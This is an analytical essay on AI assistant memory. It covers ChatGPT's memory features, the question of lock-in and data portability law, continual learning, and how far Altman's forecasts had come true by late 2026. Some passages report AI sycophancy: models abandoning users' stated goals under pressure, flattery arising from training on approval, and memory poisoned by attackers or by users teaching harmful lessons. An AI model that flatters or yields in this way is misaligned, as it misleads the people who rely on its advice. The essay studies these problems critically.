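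Some of the experiments support the more general point that memory can improve answers. Bensal and colleagues also tested cases in which the user was right and the model was wrong. With Mem0's notes, the model switched to the correct answer 87% of the time on moral questions and 38% on science and medicine. The first figure rests on very few questions, because the model got about 95% of the moral ones right without help. Even so, memory can evidently carry a user's knowledge into later chats as well as their mistakes. For example, the accountant may know that a new office building will open across the street from his café, which would be a good reason for ChatGPT to raise its estimate of how many customers he will have.

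A memory of someone's long-term goals might also protect them from their own impulses. If the accountant said in January that he mainly wants to provide for his two children, ChatGPT could remind him of this when he later says he wants to sign a lease that afternoon. Kelley and Riedl tested a similar conflict between a lasting goal and an immediate preference. They found that Qwen3 235B increasingly sided with the preference over ten rounds of pressure from a simulated user, and did so more often when the user argued from personal experience. Storing the goal is therefore not enough if the model gives it up when the user pushes back.

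OpenAI has begun to use earlier context for safety. On the day the Raines sued, it acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. It said it was also looking for ways to make them work across conversations, so that the model would still respond appropriately if someone expressed suicidal intent in one chat and then started another. The exception that lets it use some earlier chats for safety, even with memory off, moves toward that goal.

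In September 2025, OpenAI also introduced parental controls. A parent can link their account to a teenager's and turn off memory, and OpenAI may notify the parent if it detects signs of acute distress. Turning off memory may limit how attached a teenager becomes to ChatGPT, but it could also remove the history that makes a worrying message easier to recognize, unless the safety exception covers it.

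Using memory this way requires the system to save the right things. A summary that describes the accountant as "passionate about opening a café" would leave out the sleepless week and push the model towards encouraging him. A note that he is "manic" would be worse, because a new baby may be keeping him awake. The most useful record would be what he said and when, which would give ChatGPT a reason to ask him about it.

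## Whether memory ties users to one company

After six months of helping with the accountant's café plan, ChatGPT may know his savings, his preferred street and why he dropped the idea of serving lunch. A rival might give better business advice but know none of this. If he stays with ChatGPT only for that reason, he is experiencing lock-in, the cost of leaving a service that keeps a user there even when a rival is better. The argument that memory creates lock-in goes like this:

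1. An assistant becomes more useful to someone as its memory of them grows.
2. They can't easily move that memory to another company's assistant.
3. So they lose something by leaving, even for a better model.

The conclusion follows, but people may still leave if a better model is worth more to them than what they lose by switching.

### Altman's version

Kantrowitz reports that Altman believes people will get to know a chatbot, invest in it and stick around. Kantrowitz imagines a chatbot that remembers the decisions a user asked it about and draws on how they turned out to advise on the next one. He calls this a potential moat for OpenAI, meaning an advantage that rivals can't easily copy, and thinks leaving could be extremely hard for users.

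According to The AI Corner's *Sam Altman on Where AI Is Actually Going*, Altman also compared ChatGPT to a toothpaste, which people choose once and then keep buying. People rebuy toothpaste out of habit, although The AI Corner presents the comparison as a point about memory. Habit could also keep people using ChatGPT even with memory turned off. If it is the main reason they stay, making memories easy to move won't lead many more of them to switch.

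Altman had described a bigger role for memory in March 2025, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*. He said that in five years a site with a billion daily users would be worth more than the best model, because all but the most advanced models would soon become interchangeable. He also wanted people to be able to sign in to other companies' services with a personal AI that had learned about them over the years. This would be optional, but anyone who relied on it would lose the AI's memory of them in all those services if they left OpenAI.

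Even so, Altman said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, from October 2025, that he would bet against one company taking the whole consumer market, though he thinks most people will want a single AI service. In *Sam Altman on OpenAI's Plan to Win*, Kantrowitz sums up the company's strategy as keeping users "with the best models". The quality of the models would matter much less if memory were enough to keep users.

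### Whether memory keeps people

The first premise is true up to a point. People mention their job, diet and home town early on, so the tenth year of chats probably adds less than the first month. A long record would help more with the kind of advice Kantrowitz has in mind. But memory can also make answers worse, as the experiments on sycophancy showed.

There is little direct evidence that memory keeps users from leaving. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) predicts that memory will make switching harder, partly for emotional reasons among people who have confided in an assistant, and will help leading companies keep a larger share of the market. The paper leaves these predictions for others to test, and no AI company appears to have published a comparison of how long people stay with and without memory. Comparing ChatGPT users who have more and less stored memory wouldn't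 show whether memory makes them stay, because heavy users both build up more memory and have more reasons to stay. OpenAI could test this by giving memory to a random half of new users a few months before the rest.

Some people do leave ChatGPT. Engadget's *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information* suggests they might prefer Claude's coding or object to OpenAI's deal with the US Department of Defense. It says the main challenge is moving their saved context.

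Under the old system, many users had little to move to another company. The 65 people with memory entries in the study by Dash and colleagues had about 32 notes each, which someone could retype in ten minutes. The newer system, Dreaming, draws on far more material, so its users would lose more by switching.

The loss is also temporary, because the new assistant starts learning about the user immediately. If a better model saves someone ten minutes a week and teaching it about themselves takes two hours, they save time overall after 12 weeks. But they have to decide before then. In a one-week trial, they would be comparing an assistant that has their history with one that doesn't, and might wrongly conclude that the new model is worse.

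### What the rivals offer

The second premise was stronger when Altman spoke to Kantrowitz than it is now. That month, *Can the Digital Markets Act Free Users' Data in the AI Age?* (Bendinelli, 2025) said that most chatbots let people export their data but none let them import it. Within months, two of ChatGPT's main rivals were promoting import tools.

Anthropic now offers memory and memory import on every Claude plan, including the free one, according to its *Import and export your memory from Claude*. Google released import tools for Gemini in March 2026, Android Authority reports. They accept both a written memory and a full chat history, but the user has to move the files because the services don't connect directly.

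OpenAI has less to gain from such tools, since it already has the users its rivals want. In July 2026, ChatGPT had no built-in way to import memory or history from Claude, according to MemoryPlugin's *Switch from Claude to ChatGPT without starting from scratch*. MemoryPlugin sells a product that does this, so it benefits from the claim. Users can still paste a list of facts into ChatGPT and ask it to remember them.

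Microsoft and Meta can also use data they already hold. Microsoft says Copilot infers details such as users' job roles and common tasks from their chats, and can use their work data in Microsoft 365 to personalize its recommendations. According to Microsoft (2025), the workplace version began using past chats this way in a preview in November 2025, and general release is due to start in mid-September 2026. Someone who changes jobs would probably have to leave much of this behind, whichever assistant they use next.

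In January 2025 Meta said its assistant would remember details from one-to-one chats in the United States and Canada, and could draw on people's Facebook and Instagram accounts. Google lets Gemini use Gmail, Photos and YouTube history with the user's permission. It is unclear whether Microsoft or Meta offers an import tool like Anthropic's.

### Moving from ChatGPT to Claude

Suppose the user with the cashew allergy decides to move to Claude and starts by asking ChatGPT for an export of her data. The download link can take up to seven days to arrive, and the export doesn't include her memory as a clean file, according to TechCabal's *4 easy steps to move your ChatGPT memory to Claude*. Bendinelli says exports usually contain the user's messages, the replies, timestamps and references to files.

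She gets the memory itself by pasting a prompt written by Anthropic into ChatGPT. The prompt asks for every stored memory and anything else learned from past conversations, in her own words where possible and with dates if available. It also asks ChatGPT to confirm that the list is complete, though the list may still be incomplete.

She then pastes the answer into Claude, which extracts the key information and saves it as separate entries for her to review. Anthropic calls the feature experimental and warns that Claude focuses on work, so it may not keep personal details unrelated to her job. If Claude leaves out the allergy, she has to add it by hand.

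Mistakes can move too. If ChatGPT recorded a joke as a real plan, Claude could receive the note without the conversation around it. A false entry planted by an attacker could also move. And if she includes the instruction never to mention Stan, she will be sharing information about him with a second company.

Claude's memory import doesn't include her old chats, so she can't ask Claude to look up her exact words from them. Any derived memory that ChatGPT left out of its answer also stays with OpenAI. She has to reconnect her email and calendar, although Bendinelli notes that many assistants use the same technical standard for these connections, so companies could let users transfer their settings and permissions.

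She could also import the chats into Gemini. Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* allows files of up to 5 gigabytes, five times a day. A lifetime of speech would fit in one file as plain text, so size isn't a problem unless she has uploaded a lot of images. But Google uses imported chats to improve its services, including by training its models. In April 2026 the tool wasn't available in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK, where people have some of the strongest legal rights to move their data.

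### Whether a new model can use old notes

Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, tested how well one model can use another's memory. They wrote 48 artificial histories with 160 questions each and had two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, take notes on them. Qwen answered 47% of the questions correctly from its own notes but only 34% from Llama's. Llama answered 38% correctly from its own notes and 48% from Qwen's.

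The models could use each other's notes well enough, but Llama wrote worse ones. About 80% of the accuracy lost by using notes came from what the models left out or damaged when writing them. Switching to a better assistant doesn't fix that, because it can't recover a fact the old one never wrote down.

With the original history, Qwen could rebuild its notes to at least 90% of their normal performance for 34 of the 48 histories, typically for about 76 cents. Rewriting the inherited notes without the history never reached that level. Llama failed even with the history because it ran out of room to write its answer. The models were small and the histories were tidy and artificial, but the results suggest that the chat export is more useful than the summary to a departing user.

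*MIGRO* (2026) shows that a well-designed memory can still work after several moves between models. It passed from a Qwen model to a larger one from Mistral and then to Google's Gemma, and each new model could keep adding to it. All three did better with the memory than with a simple keyword search or only the most recent history. The commercial assistants don't share such a design, so users can't move their memories this way today, but the result is evidence that companies could make it possible.

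### What European law requires

The GDPR gives people a right to take their data to another service when a company processes it automatically on the basis of consent or a contract. This right doesn't cover the profile ChatGPT wrote. *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification* (2026) applies the right to data a company observed while someone used its service, as well as data they provided, so the right probably covers Computer History's record of clicks. The right doesn't apply when using it would harm other people's rights, as it might for a transcript that includes a dinner guest's secrets.

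The Digital Markets Act goes further by requiring the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers, to offer "continuous and real-time" portability. Bendinelli wants the EU to apply this to AI assistants. The accountant could then use both ChatGPT and a rival for a month, give them the same information, and compare their advice. This would remove much of the bias in a short trial. But the act covers data that users provide or generate through their activity, so OpenAI could argue that a profile it wrote itself is exempt.

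The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament* (2026), published in April, listed seven gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act, and OpenAI wasn't one of them. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft were listed, but for services such as search, WhatsApp and Windows. Bendinelli thinks ChatGPT probably exceeds the act's thresholds of 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU. The law firm Hausfeld argues in *Regulating artificial intelligence* that ChatGPT could count as a "virtual assistant", a category already in the act.

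The European Commission decided not to amend the act but said it would assess whether some AI services belong in that category. Its *DMA Review* lists five themes for AI, including access to data and equal access to operating systems, but none is specifically about moving a user's memory. If the Commission designates ChatGPT, OpenAI will have six months to comply.

### Shared formats and memory the user holds

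A right to move data is more useful if the new assistant can interpret the data. *Memory Canonicalization* (2026) points out that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude have no shared format for memories. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic developed to connect assistants to outside services, standardizes how memories are transferred but not how they represent facts. One system might store "vegetarian until May, now eats fish" as a sentence, while another has a single field for diet.

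Goyal and Ray found that a fixed set of fields moved between models almost perfectly. Qwen scored 99% whichever model had filled them in. But they designed the fields around the facts in their test, and what an assistant needs to remember about a real person is much less predictable. A standard format would probably have a place for allergies but not for a dislike of cramped solo seating.

*Data Portability Revisited* (Fenwick, Fertik and colleagues, 2025) argues that today's portability rights still mostly serve companies, because data only moves from one company's store to another's. The paper proposes that people gather their data in a secure space of their own, which AI services would use. One author, Paulius Jurcys, co-founded Prifina, a company that promotes this approach. The accountant could then change assistants by giving the new one access to his data and withdrawing the old one's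 access. He would still have to trust each company not to keep a copy of what its assistant had read, and the new assistant might interpret his records differently.

### Rebuilding the memory from email and files

Users may not need to transfer much if they can connect a new assistant to the same email and files. The accountant's inbox would show where he works, what he has booked and whom he has asked about premises. If a landlord sent him the terms of a lease, the new assistant could read the original, which is more reliable than ChatGPT's note about it.

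This is a strong reply to the lock-in argument if Altman's forecast means only that AI will have read all of someone's emails and documents. Those records exist outside OpenAI, so reading them can make ChatGPT much more useful without making it much harder to leave.

That reply is weaker for anything that exists only in OpenAI's systems. If the accountant told nobody but ChatGPT that he had barely slept for a week, that information would be in his exported chats but not in his email. A device that listened at home would be a bigger problem because there might be no other record of what it heard. If it deleted the audio and kept only its own notes, he might not have a right to take the notes with him. Total capture would therefore tie people to one company far more tightly than ChatGPT's current memory does.

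Rebuilding a memory also depends on the companies that control people's email, messages and devices. In December 2025 the European Commission opened an antitrust investigation into a Meta policy that kept other companies' AI assistants off WhatsApp. A month later the Commission began proceedings to specify how Google must open Android to rival AI services. If Google made Gmail easier for Gemini to use than for ChatGPT, years of archived email could tie people to Google.

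## Whether memory is the next large advance in AI

A memory could make ChatGPT harder to leave without being a great advance in AI. Altman never ranked memory above reasoning, as some headlines said he did, but there is a reasonable argument for that view:

1. Human assistants can read and remember only so much, which limits how much they can help.
2. AI doesn't need to have that limit.
3. What now holds AI back most is missing information about the user, more than poor reasoning.
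4. So better memory will bring the next large gain.

Altman stated the first two premises to Kantrowitz. He came close to stating the third in August 2026, when he told Senra that the main problem with AI products is that they have too little useful context.

The first premise is true but may matter less than it seems. For about twenty years, email search has given human assistants nearly perfect recall of their employers' correspondence. This saved them time but didn't make poor assistants good. A defender could reply that a search helps only if someone thinks to run it, while an AI that had read everything could point out a connection nobody was looking for. That is an advantage, but noticing the connection takes reasoning as well as memory.

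The second premise holds for storage, which is cheap, but not yet for recall, because models tend to make more mistakes as their context grows. Nothing suggests that this problem is permanent. The third premise is the most doubtful.

### A poor reasoner that remembers everything

Suppose a nurse called Maria has two AI assistants. The first is about as good at reasoning as the original ChatGPT of 2022, but it can search a complete record of her life. The second is as good at reasoning as the best models of December 2026, but it knows nothing about her.

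She asks what she promised her brother when he lent her money for a car. The second assistant can't answer, however well it reasons. The first will find the answer easily if she wrote "I promise to pay you back by June." But if she wrote "I'll see you right when Mum's house sells", it has to recognize this as a promise and notice that her brother told her a year later to forget about it. If it reasons badly, it can get the answer wrong even though the task depends mostly on memory.

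Next she asks whether to leave nursing and train as a radiographer. The first assistant has her mortgage payments, exam results and ten years of complaints about night shifts, but may do little more than recite them. The second can compare salaries, find courses and work out how long her savings would last, and it could get most of the facts it needs by questioning her for a quarter of an hour. Users can often give an assistant the facts it lacks but can't easily make up for a lack of judgment, which is a good reason to doubt the third premise.

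However, Maria can report only what she knows about herself. She might say she gave up two evening courses because they were dull, when her messages show she dropped both within a month of starting night shifts. An assistant would need the record and good reasoning to point this out.

Finally, she asks for a proof of a theorem. The record of her life is no use here, and the better reasoner wins easily.

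So the third premise is true of only some tasks. The career question also suggests that a record becomes more valuable as the model reading it improves. That is probably the best argument for expecting large gains from memory soon, because models now reason well enough that missing facts limit them more often.

But better models are still bringing large gains of their own. OpenAI put GPT-6.2 into ordinary chats on 23 November 2026, about seven weeks after GPT-6. According to Releasebot's *ChatGPT Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which collects OpenAI's announcements, the new model scored 65% on an internal test of expert-level tasks at the lowest reasoning setting, up from 52%. It followed especially difficult instructions 78.1% of the time, up from 62.5%. OpenAI announced no change to memory with the release.

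A direct test would compare an older and a newer model, each with and without the user's records. OpenAI's published memory scores can't settle the question because they only compare versions of memory with one another.

### Remembering a job and getting better at it

A complete record of someone's life would not by itself give an assistant continual learning. A nurse who is taught to find difficult veins may have forgotten most of the patients after six months but will be much better at the job.

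Recalling events and gaining skill can be entirely separate abilities. In 1953, brain surgery left an American patient, Henry Molaison, unable to form lasting memories of new events. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror. He improved over three days without remembering that he had tried it before. Conversely, ChatGPT with a perfect transcript of every chat could quote every correction a user had ever made, but its underlying model would start each task with the same skill.

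*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares today's models to people with Molaison's kind of amnesia, because what the models learn in the context window doesn't change their weights. If anything, the comparison understates the models' limitation, since practice did change Molaison's brain.

In ordinary work, the difference between saving notes and changing the model is less sharp. A note such as "cut the long pauses" can improve the next video an assistant edits, even though the model hasn't changed. People disagree about how much notes like this can improve an assistant's work.

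### Patel's case for continual learning

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, thinks current AI models can't learn on the job the way people do. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), he describes spending over a hundred hours building AI tools to tidy transcripts and pick out clips, and rates the results five out of ten. He thinks a human editor might have started no better but would have improved with feedback.

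Patel asks readers to imagine teaching the saxophone by giving a student one attempt, sending her away, and handing written notes on her mistakes to the next beginner. No beginner could play well just from reading the notes, however good they became. He saw something similar in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which condenses long sessions into summaries. It often undid a hard-won improvement because the summary left out the reason for it.

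Patel estimated that if AI progress stopped in June 2025, AI would replace less than a quarter of white-collar employment. He gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed that the lack of continual learning was a major obstacle, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*.

One weakness of the saxophone comparison is that a language model is not a beginner. It is more like an experienced saxophonist who joins a new band and gets notes on how the band plays each tune. She would do well at the first rehearsal, though not as well as after six months. It is unclear how much valuable work requires that kind of experience on the job.

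Patel's experience suggests another way to keep what a model learns. When he rewrote the model's bad paragraphs during a session, its suggestions improved after about four paragraphs, but the improvement was lost when the session ended. The model had evidently learned his taste from examples, so placing the rewrites in the next session's context window, instead of a summary, might restore much of the improvement. Zhou and colleagues found that original messages worked better than summaries for recalling facts, and the same may be true of skills.

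### Amodei's case for longer contexts

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended a similar view when he spoke to Patel in February 2026. He compared learning within the context window to human learning on the job, but called it "a little weaker and a little short term". He thought it might be enough, together with the broad skills models gain in training, for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center". He considered longer contexts an engineering problem, not a research problem.

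Amodei said that a new programmer might take six months to learn a company's code, but a model can read it into its context window. Patel replied that programming is unusual because the code is a written memory of the work. Amodei answered that Patel was conceding his point, since the model then gets everything it needs from the context window.

Both have a point, and the remaining question is how much of a job anyone writes down. Recording everything in an office would help Amodei's side, because it could give other jobs something like the written memory that programmers already have. But a recording of a video editor at work would not always show why she made each cut.

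To hold six months of work in context, a model would also need a much longer window than most have. Someone who read eight hours a day at 240 words a minute for 125 working days would read 14.4 million words, or about 19 million tokens.

Amodei gave roughly even odds that within one to three years AI would do Patel's editing as well as a person with six months' experience, and he was nearly certain it would within ten years. He also thought researchers had a good chance of solving continual learning in one to two years, though he expected trillions of dollars in revenue even without it. Transformer reports that his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a solution in 2026.

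In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel argued that the AI companies' behavior is evidence against models soon being able to learn on the job. The companies were paying for elaborate training to teach models to use web browsers and Excel, which would be wasted effort if models could soon do that. This is only moderate evidence, because a company that expected a breakthrough in two years would still want to sell a model that could use Excel now.

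Patel still considered the problem unsolved in August 2026, according to Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*. OpenAI's release notes up to 2 December mention no feature that updates ChatGPT's weights to learn from an individual user. Companies may have made more progress in private, but little time remains for Douglas's prediction to come true.

### Zero out of ten for memory

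*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as matching the range and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It uses a theory that psychologists developed from tests of human intelligence to score models on ten abilities, each worth ten points. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, but both got zero for storing long-term memories.

The memory tasks test both recall and learning. In one, the system must recall an address that the user mentioned earlier in the day. In another, it must format a balance sheet to a standard discussed that week. A score of zero therefore doesn't establish whether recall or learning matters more. Zero also seems too low for ChatGPT as a product, which could already draw on past chats and in 2025 passed about two thirds of OpenAI's own recall test. It is easier to defend as a score for the model alone.

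Memory storage was GPT-5's largest gap, but it accounted for only 10 of the 43 missing points. By this measure, AI had been improving quickly without gains in memory storage, since the total rose by 30 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5 while the memory score stayed at zero.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to weighting all ten abilities equally because a system's speed could then make up for its lack of lasting memory. Yet it is hard to call a system generally intelligent if it retains nothing new between sessions. He says many current models use large context windows or retrieval to "fake persistence".

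*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) includes scores that use a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and then takes a root, so a strong ability can't make up for a missing one. For example, GPT-5 scored 67% for fluency in retrieving knowledge and 0% for avoiding made-up answers. The ordinary average is 33.5%, but the paper gives a geometric mean of 0.1%. (Strictly it would be zero, so the calculation presumably replaces zeros with a tiny number.)

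Memory storage was the only one of the ten main abilities on which GPT-5 scored zero, so under this kind of formula memory becomes by far the most important thing to improve. That result follows largely from the choice of formula. The formula may be right for deciding whether a system resembles a capable adult, but it doesn't measure whether Maria would gain more from an assistant that remembered her or one that reasoned better.

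### Continual learning in 2026

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tested several ways of keeping a model up to date as new subjects arrive, facts change and an agent gains experience. Some methods rewrite the instructions and lessons in the context window, while others change the weights. The rewriting methods adapted quickly to each new stage but did worse on later tasks. Online reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to make rewarded answers more likely, handled changed facts best but was sensitive to unreliable rewards.

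These results partly support Patel's doubts about notes. But the paper concludes that continual learning is more than one ability, and that some changes require new weights while others need only outside aids. Maria's new address is easy to look up, for example, but a sense of which of her jokes a patient will enjoy is harder to write down.

Unreliable rewards are common at work. A manager might approve a report because it is Friday afternoon, and a model that learned from that approval would learn the wrong lesson. OpenAI's April 2025 update had already shown that training on users' approval can contribute to flattery. In his August predictions, Patel warns that if a shared model learned from everyone, some users could deliberately teach it something harmful.

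Changing the weights may also invalidate earlier tests and safety reviews, because companies run them on one exact set of weights. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that this "loss of certification", not computing time, is the main drawback of continual learning after release. The paper proposes a way for a model to keep learning while the released file stays the same. It breaks the case for this into eight steps, supporting one with a proof and six with measurements, and leaves the last open. Even if all eight hold, an unchanged file is a weaker assurance than unchanged behavior, since a model that learns something will answer some questions differently.

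Patel suggests monthly or quarterly inspections in place of a single round of tests before release. He also points out that giving each user their own weights would be expensive. Chips run a large model efficiently only when many requests share the same weights. For a model like DeepSeek-V3, he estimates that this takes over 2,400 requests at a time. Serving one person with their own full set of weights might take more than a hundred times as much computing per answer. Small personal add-ons to shared weights could avoid much of this extra computing.

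For now, these costs favor Altman's May 2025 design, in which all users share the same weights and memory is stored as text. People could therefore have a lifelong memory in ChatGPT long before they have an assistant that learns on the job.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that he found it with the company's model, Claude. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof was one of the year's largest advances, and a record of Alpöge's life could hardly have helped produce it,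 so it is good evidence against the third premise as a general claim about AI.

Memory may still have mattered a great deal. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it as correct the next day, in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Even at ten tokens a line, that is 170 million tokens, or 170 times what most leading models can take in at once. Unless Claude had a far longer window than Anthropic sells, something outside it must have carried results from one stretch of work to the next. (Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) also confirms a version of 76,000 lines, posted on 25 November, which might just fit in one window, but the long version came first.)

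The proof files themselves could do much of this. Once Lean has checked an intermediate result, Claude can use its short statement in later work without rereading the proof. Few stored memories are as reliable. No comparable tool checks whether ChatGPT is right that a user has celiac disease, for example. It is unclear how much Claude also relied on notes from earlier sessions, though a list of failed approaches could have saved a lot of repeated work.

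This is memory of a project, and it supports the claim that AI does better on long tasks when it can store its work and return to it, which is broader than Altman's claim. It also fits Patel's observation about programming, because mathematicians, like programmers, write down most of what the next person needs.

### How much of the forecast had come true by December 2026

Altman gave no date for his forecast in December 2025, so it can't fail in 2026. The version reported in The Independent did include a date, and it will almost certainly fail that year. How much progress OpenAI has made toward the forecast depends on whether Altman meant the modest claim about emails and documents or literally infinite, perfect memory.

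| Part | Reading your emails and documents | "Infinite, perfect memory" |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Largely achieved for people who connect their accounts | Far off, since most of life away from the computer goes unrecorded |
| Capacity | Achieved through search | Storage is cheap, but no model on sale can take in a whole life at once |
| Accuracy | Useful but unreliable | Not achieved |
| Availability | Wide, with limits by plan and region | No product offers it |

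OpenAI has also been adding ways for users to keep things out of ChatGPT's memory. Since August, users have been able to set an existing project's memory to stay within the project. Since October, they have been able to lock a chat, and according to OpenAI, messages they send while it is locked don't personalize their regular chats. These gaps shouldn't count against the forecast, because users choose them.

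Accuracy is improving quickly. ChatGPT's failure rate on OpenAI's recall test nearly halved between 2025 and 2026. Over the same period, its score for following preferences rose 16 points from 55.3%, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*. If the recall failure rate kept falling by the same proportion each year, it would drop below 2% in 2030. ChatGPT's memory would then be very good but not perfect, and the last few errors may be harder to remove than the first.

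OpenAI doesn't claim to have reached Altman's goal, and its help page still warns that memory doesn't retain every detail. When OpenAI announced on 10 November that it was retiring its older voice modes, it said it was still improving continuity across conversations in voice chats, according to Releasebot's copy of the announcement.

The largest recent change in availability concerns dots, assistants that keep working between conversations and can point out a price increase or a scheduling clash without being asked. OpenAI introduced them on 29 September for some of its more expensive plans. On 2 December it extended them to Plus subscribers in supported regions, and to Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland, but they are still unavailable to free users.

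### When the August 2026 forecast falls due

Altman's forecast to Cory Levy in August has a calendar deadline only if IANS was right to paraphrase him as saying six months. Counting from its report of 19 August, that deadline is 19 February 2027. The phrase "one model generation" is better documented, and by that measure the assistant he forecast may already be overdue, because ChatGPT was running GPT-5.6 when IANS published the interview and OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. But Altman could have known that GPT-6 was coming and meant the generation after it.

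IANS wrote that OpenAI could unveil the assistant within six months, so a public demonstration would be enough to meet the deadline. The assistant would have to follow the user's screen, meetings and calls in real time, with permission, and connect them with older records. It would also have to offer help during the work, as in Altman's example of the sales email, rather than only summarize meetings afterwards.

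OpenAI already has most of the parts in separate products. Computer History follows activity on a Mac, the Meetings plugin takes notes on what people say, and dots can act without a new request. Combining them by February looks feasible, at least for a demonstration.

It will be harder to tell whether the assistant is "incredibly useful", as Altman expected. One simple sign would be whether people still have it switched on after six months, since owners of earlier life archives seldom used them.
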